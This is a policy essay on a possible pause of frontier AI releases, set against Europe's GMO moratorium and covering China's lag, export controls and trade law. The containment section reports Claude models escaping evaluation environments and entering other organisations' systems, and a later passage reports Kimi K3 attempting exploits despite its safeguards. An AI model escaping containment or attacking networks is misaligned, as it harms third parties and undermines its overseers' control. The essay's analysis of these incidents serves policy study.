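The argument is also much stronger for testing than for hiring, security clearances, or negotiations between 27 governments. Better models help people design better tests and could help run them, but they do little to speed up those other tasks. Much of the delay in the AI Act came from agreeing on a text and then writing standards, and its slowest parts had nothing to do with how much anyone knew about AI models.

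The argument also depends on capabilities being delayed. Amodei would gain his extra time by slowing development, whereas a release pause would probably delay dangerous capabilities by under four months. A regulator would have the full 18 months to prepare for misuse by customers, but to deal with dangers inside the company it would have to build an institution in about the time it takes to fill a senior post.

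### How would the pause end?

The GMO freeze was meant to end when labelling and tracing laws were adopted, a condition anyone could check. But most of the governments that had set this condition were still not persuaded once it was met. A checkable condition helps only if someone is both obliged and willing to act on it.

The civil society groups that called for a global moratorium in September 2026 set five conditions, which are much harder to check. The first contains two separate tests, so the table splits it.

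| Condition | Could anyone check it? | Who would certify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment against internationally agreed standards | Yes, once the standards exist | Assessors whom nobody has yet accredited |
| Effective containment and shutdown | Only partly | The same assessors |
| Disclosure of safety spending, incidents and failed tests | Yes, with a right to inspect the books | Auditors or a regulator |
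| Human rights and environmental checks, backed by liability | The law, yes; the quality of the checks, hardly | Legislatures, then courts |
| Ban on capabilities nobody can control | The ban, yes; compliance, not yet | Nobody, without a measure of self-improvement |
| Strict controls in critical sectors | Yes | National governments |

Disclosure is the easiest part of oversight to build. Companies already publish safety reports, and Khan considers transparency the part of OpenAI's framework that is closest to ready. A regulator would mostly need to set a format for the reports and see unredacted copies.

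International standards seem likely to take the longest. Even with one legislature and one set of courts, the EU had to postpone its rules for high-risk AI because standards were late. An agreement that included the United States and China would presumably take longer. The groups could speed this up by accepting the standards of a few countries that have frontier developers, but then the moratorium would end on terms that most of the world had not agreed to.

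Containment is a different problem, because a test can show that containment failed but can't show that it never will. Testing can also cause the failures. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and got into other organisations' systems, and Mascellino notes that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents too. Certifiers would be running the same experiments that went wrong before. A workable condition would name particular tests, such as whether a model can break out of a specified system within a given number of attempts, though passing them would not prove that a model is safe in general. The condition would still be demanding, and the developers' record suggests that some of them would have failed it in 2026.

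A deadline could stop conditions like these from turning a pause into a permanent ban, but it could also reward companies for delay. Under OpenAI's framework, CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but couldn't block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI had not finished by the deadline. Khan concludes that the check would constrain developers only as far as CAISI could keep up. A company could benefit from answering CAISI's questions slowly. Anthropic's rival framework of June 2026 would let the government block or reverse a deployment, which would remove that incentive but also the pressure on the government to finish.

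Under Europe's old GMO directive, authorities had 90 days to decide on a field trial, not counting time spent waiting for information they had requested from the applicant. An AI law could use the same rule for individual models and let applicants appeal if the regulator kept asking for more.

The deadline for the whole pause is harder to set. If a release pause expired after 18 months, companies would have a strong incentive to wait it out, since they could go on training and using new models and would lose mainly sales. If it had no end date, opponents of the technology could wait instead, as France and Austria did with GMOs. Legislators can also move a deadline, as the EU did with the AI Act, though it had to do so openly.

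A better rule might end the pause on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to renew it, after a public report on which conditions remain unmet and who is responsible for the delay. Developers could not count on the pause ending then, because their failure to cooperate would be a reason to renew it. Governments that wanted to continue the pause would have to find a majority and defend the decision, something Europe's governments avoided doing for five and a half years.

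## Could one country or bloc freeze releases alone?

One country or bloc could stop developers from openly selling new models to its own businesses, but it could not keep equally strong models out for long. Anyone can download the best Chinese open-weight models, which are roughly three months behind the best public American ones. If the EU froze releases alone, AI development elsewhere would hardly be affected. A freeze by the United States alone would reach nearly all the leading developers, but their customers could switch to Chinese models within months.

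The GMO freeze covered a single market, while farmers elsewhere planted more GM crops every year. Europe could tolerate that because maize grown in Iowa didn't affect anyone in Austria until someone shipped the grain there. But a criminal can use an AI model in one country to attack a hospital in another.

### Grain in ports, models on the internet

Inspectors could sample a cargo of maize and test it for modified DNA. The checks were far from perfect. In 2005 the Swiss seed company Syngenta admitted that it had accidentally sold an unapproved maize, Bt10, as Bt11 for four years, and that some of it had reached Europe. But most grain came through a few ports, from large traders who stood to lose a whole cargo if it failed a test.

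A hosted model is the form of AI release most like a cargo of GM crops. Its developer is a known company that takes payments and keeps records, so a regulator can fine it for serving local customers. Some people would get around a freeze by hiding their location, as many Italians did when their government blocked ChatGPT in 2023. A multinational could also buy access legally through an office abroad.

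New models could also arrive inside other products. A law firm in Paris might buy software from a company in Singapore without knowing that the software sends every question to a new American model. The EU addressed a similar problem with oil from GM crops by making each business in the supply chain keep records.

Open-weight models are the hardest to stop. A government could forbid cloud companies from hosting a new one and businesses from building products on it, but it has no practical way to find a copy on a private computer.

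How much these gaps matter depends on the danger. Schools and large employers would mostly obey the law, so a national freeze could slow the disruption of jobs and classrooms fairly well. Fraudsters and hackers would not obey it, so a national freeze would work less well against misuse by customers, which is otherwise one of the dangers a release pause handles best.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

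Estimates from 2026 run from three months to nine.

CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in April. The gap looked like two months on the tests DeepSeek chose, but CAISI added tests that were not public. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular comparison of chatbots and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

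Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag by finding when a public proprietary model had first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap is wider in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares models on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests, where the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scores highest among open-weight models. The writer Dan Wang puts the general lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

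| Date in 2026 | Chinese model | Lag | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI |
| July | Kimi K3 | 95 days | Raschka |
| October | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| November | Chinese laboratories in general | 6 to 9 months | Wang |
| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |

Raschka's measure is the most useful for judging a release pause because it compares publicly available models. Suppose American releases had stopped on 3 December, when Claude Fable 5.2 was the strongest public model. If Chinese laboratories kept to a lag of about three months, one of their open-weight models would match it by about March 2027. For the remaining 15 months of an 18-month freeze, the strongest public models would probably be Chinese. In hacking, Chinese models might take six or seven months to catch up.

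### The EU alone

An EU freeze would cover every developer, but only for sales in Europe, a market of about 450 million people. The AI Office can already order a model withdrawn from that market. No European company is at the frontier, so nearly all the models held back would be American or Chinese.

If Europe froze releases alone, American developers would lose some European revenue and continue developing new models. The research speed s, from the formula for how much time a pause buys, would stay very close to 1, and dangerous capabilities would arrive at almost the same time. European employers, schools and courts would change more slowly, which has some value. But the freeze would not protect Europe from attacks by people who had bought the new models elsewhere.

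Such a freeze could even leave Europe more exposed, since its security teams would have older tools than attackers do. An exemption for vetted defenders, like the one Anthropic made for Mythos Preview, would fix much of this. But they would still need an American company to offer them the model and the American government not to object.

### The United States alone

The United States could stop frontier models at their source, which the EU could never do with GMOs. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are all American, so a US law could stop them from releasing new models anywhere in the world. In June 2026 a single export-control order took two Anthropic models off sale everywhere.

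Chinese developers would gain customers if the United States froze releases alone. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. A business that could not buy next year's Claude would therefore have a cheap alternative. A US government that banned its own new models would presumably want to ban the Chinese ones too, but it could only stop American businesses from using them, not Indian or Brazilian ones.

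Some of those customers would move to models with weaker safeguards. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It was much less capable than the best American models, which the institutes tested with their safeguards switched off. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The American models averaged 20 out of 41.

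A freeze might slow Chinese laboratories too, if they learn from American products. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, or training their models on answers from American ones. China's commerce ministry called the claim groundless and said many companies use the technique, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

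mtslive's *America First* draws out what this would mean for a slowdown. If Chinese progress depends on public American models, then American companies could slow open-weight models everywhere by releasing more slowly, with no treaty, while their internal research went on. The post admits that this is speculation and notes that Chinese laboratories have invented techniques that American ones now use.

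Chinese developers could keep learning from Claude Fable 5.2 throughout the freeze, so they would probably match it. Going well beyond it would be harder without a stronger model to copy, though nobody has measured how much harder.

### The United States with its allies

Extending a freeze to the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea would cover few additional frontier developers, but it would stop an American company from launching through a London subsidiary. It would also let governments bar businesses in most rich countries from using new Chinese models. If they did, Chinese companies would lose many of the customers most able to pay.

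People everywhere could still download the weights, and China could sell to the rest of the world. Xi Jinping has already called for an AI governance framework among countries of the Global South and presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI.

| | EU alone | United States alone | United States and allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | All, for sales in Europe | American ones, worldwide | All, in allied countries; American ones, worldwide |
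| Users without new American models | Europeans | Everyone | Everyone |
| Main leaks | Hidden locations, foreign offices, open weights | Chinese models | Chinese open weights, sales in other countries |
| Developers outside | Carry on as before | Chinese ones gain customers worldwide | Chinese ones gain customers outside the alliance |

An alliance would also need American leadership, which does not exist at the moment. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared in September that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). That same week, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

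### Can a pause outlast the lead over China?

Amodei stated the objection in his September essay, even though he was arguing for a slowdown. He wrote that pacing would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes", chiefly China. If democracies slowed down by more than that lead, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious national security risk.

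David Sacks was among those who argued that slowing down lets adversaries catch up, and Trump made the same objection when he said "whoever wins AI, wins." *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know the call for a slowdown was a bid for regulatory capture. His two arguments don't fit together well, because a voluntary slowdown would help China just as much as a compulsory one.

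Beijing responded to the essay on 14 September. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt its governance. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony. The state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook".

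The Chinese critics had a point, because in the same essay Amodei asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admitted a global slowdown would need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

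The objection is much weaker against a release pause than against a development pause. Let L be the American research lead in months, and suppose that Chinese research continues at normal speed. A pause of P months costs American companies P × (1 − s) months of progress, so the lead lasts until:

P = L ÷ (1 − s)

| Lead at the start | Research stops (s = 0) | Research falls like GMO field trials (s = 0.24) | Research barely slows (s = 0.8) |
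|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4 months | 15 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 10.5 months | 40 months |

With s at 0.8, an 18-month release pause would use up 3.6 months of the lead. That would erase a three-month lead but only about half of an eight-month one. The true research lead may be longer than the published figures, because American companies hold back stronger models, though Chinese companies may do the same.

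A release pause delays dangers inside American companies by P × (1 − s), which is also the research lead it gives up. A pause that leaves the lead intact therefore hasn't slowed research or delayed those dangers. For dangers from customers, the public gap limits how long the freeze works, because it starts to fail once Chinese open-weight models catch up with the last American release.

### Chips and an agreement with China

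Advocates of a slowdown have two main replies to the China objection, and each causes problems for the other.

Export controls could make the lead last longer. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that having about nine times China's computing power gives America a bigger advantage than a few months' lead in research. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese rival might do research 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore slow down, spend more on safety and still keep up. Wang gives a ratio of seven to one and expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to approach the leading American ones.

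Parrack's plan, though, caps research and lets companies keep deploying AI, which is the reverse of a release pause. Part of the argument is that the United States could put nine times as many AI workers into its economy and its defence. Under a release pause, those workers would run on old models.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a similar tenfold advantage and estimates that the safety rules people actually propose would change the race by perhaps 1 or 2%. That seems fair for testing and reporting rules, but it does not carry over to an 18-month halt to sales, which is a far bigger intervention.

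The other reply is to seek a deal with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate hard. If China insisted on racing, they would have the United States restart research and go as slowly as it could without losing.

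Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's difficulty to the Associated Press: if the United States wants help with safety while restricting China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) think that China's refusal probably reflects geopolitics more than a permanent position, and may change as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. They also warn that the tools for verifying a slowdown are immature.

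A deal on releases would need fewer such tools, because each side could see what the other was selling. But it would ask more of China, because American companies could keep improving their hosted models in private, while Chinese companies would have to give up the open releases that win them users abroad. Some of their staff also see open release as a matter of principle. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that frontier AI should be open and cheap for everyone, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make it so.

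So far the two governments have agreed on a much smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced after Xi's state visit to Washington in September.

### Would trade law allow it?

Trade law could be used against a release freeze, but a legal challenge would probably take too long to end one. The rules that the GMO freeze broke cover food, pests and disease, so they would not apply. The WTO's agreement on technical standards covers goods, such as a car with an AI system built in. A hosted model is much more like a service, and WTO members have never settled how to classify a downloaded file.

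The main treaty for services is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Both the EU and the United States have promised to open their markets to computer services, which probably include hosted AI models. The closest precedent is Antigua's complaint against American restrictions on online gambling. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a total ban on a service a country had promised to admit amounted to a quota of zero and so broke the agreement.

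GATS also has a rule against undue delay. Where a service needs authorisation, the authorities must tell the applicant their decision within a reasonable time. An EU approval system that left applications undecided, as governments did with GM crops, would therefore be open to much the same complaint as the one brought in 2003.

An AI release freeze would have better defences under trade law than the GMO freeze had. GATS allows measures needed to protect public order or human life. In the gambling case, the United States persuaded the judges that its laws protected public morals and order, but lost because it seemed to let American companies take bets on horse races remotely. An EU freeze that exempted less capable models, and so spared the French developer Mistral, could fail for the same reason.

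A government might also plead national security. The United States holds that each country judges its own security needs, but WTO panels have rejected this view. In 2019 a panel said it could check whether an emergency in international relations existed, and in 2022 other panels rejected the American security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs. The EU would find it hard to describe its trade with the United States as such an emergency.

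An American freeze would raise fewer trade-law problems, because trade law protects foreign companies and the freeze would mostly restrict American ones. China could still complain if Washington banned Chinese models.

Timing makes a WTO challenge less important. The WTO took more than three years to report on the GMO complaint, so an 18-month freeze would end before any ruling, and it does not normally award compensation for past losses. Its Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing. But the EU and China have agreed to use arbitration for appeals between themselves, so a Chinese complaint against Europe could still reach a binding result.

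### American pressure on EU digital rules

The United States would probably not wait for the WTO. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Ten days later Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations. In August he threatened further tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries that kept such rules.

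The threats became more specific that December, after the European Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million. The US trade representative's office named European companies, including Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in the United States. The State Department then barred five Europeans from entering the country, among them Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind much of the EU's digital law. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not impose tariffs under an emergency-powers law, but other trade laws still allow tariffs after an investigation.

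These disputes were about social media, competition and tax. A freeze on new American models would cost American companies far more than a €120 million fine, so the response would probably be harsher. The United States spent years on a lawsuit over maize, but it could respond to an AI freeze by restricting exports of the chips that European data centres need. Europe would be best protected if it froze releases jointly with the United States, which would then have no reason to retaliate.

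### Would European rules spread?

Europe's GMO rules influenced even farmers who sold nothing there. American soybean growers held back new varieties because traders mix grain from thousands of farms, and one unapproved variety could make a shipment unsellable in Europe. Following Europe's rules everywhere was the cheapest way to keep the European market.

An AI company can sell its old model in Paris and its new one in New York from the same data centre. It can also withhold a model from Europe, as Meta did in 2024, when the licence for its open-weight Llama 3.2 models that could process images gave no rights to companies and individuals based in the EU. A European freeze would therefore be unlikely to stop releases elsewhere, except perhaps in countries whose governments chose to copy it.

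Rules on how developers train and test models could spread more easily, since a company trains a model once and sells it in many countries. A developer that had to secure its weights or admit inspectors as a condition of selling in Europe could hardly do so for European customers alone. The Future of Life Institute wants something like this. In September its president, Aguirre, urged every country to require licences before both development and release, and to shut out companies that could not meet basic safety requirements. The threat of losing one market might not change much, because a developer could forgo European sales for a year or two, but forgoing sales in Europe, Japan, India and Brazil at once would be much harder.
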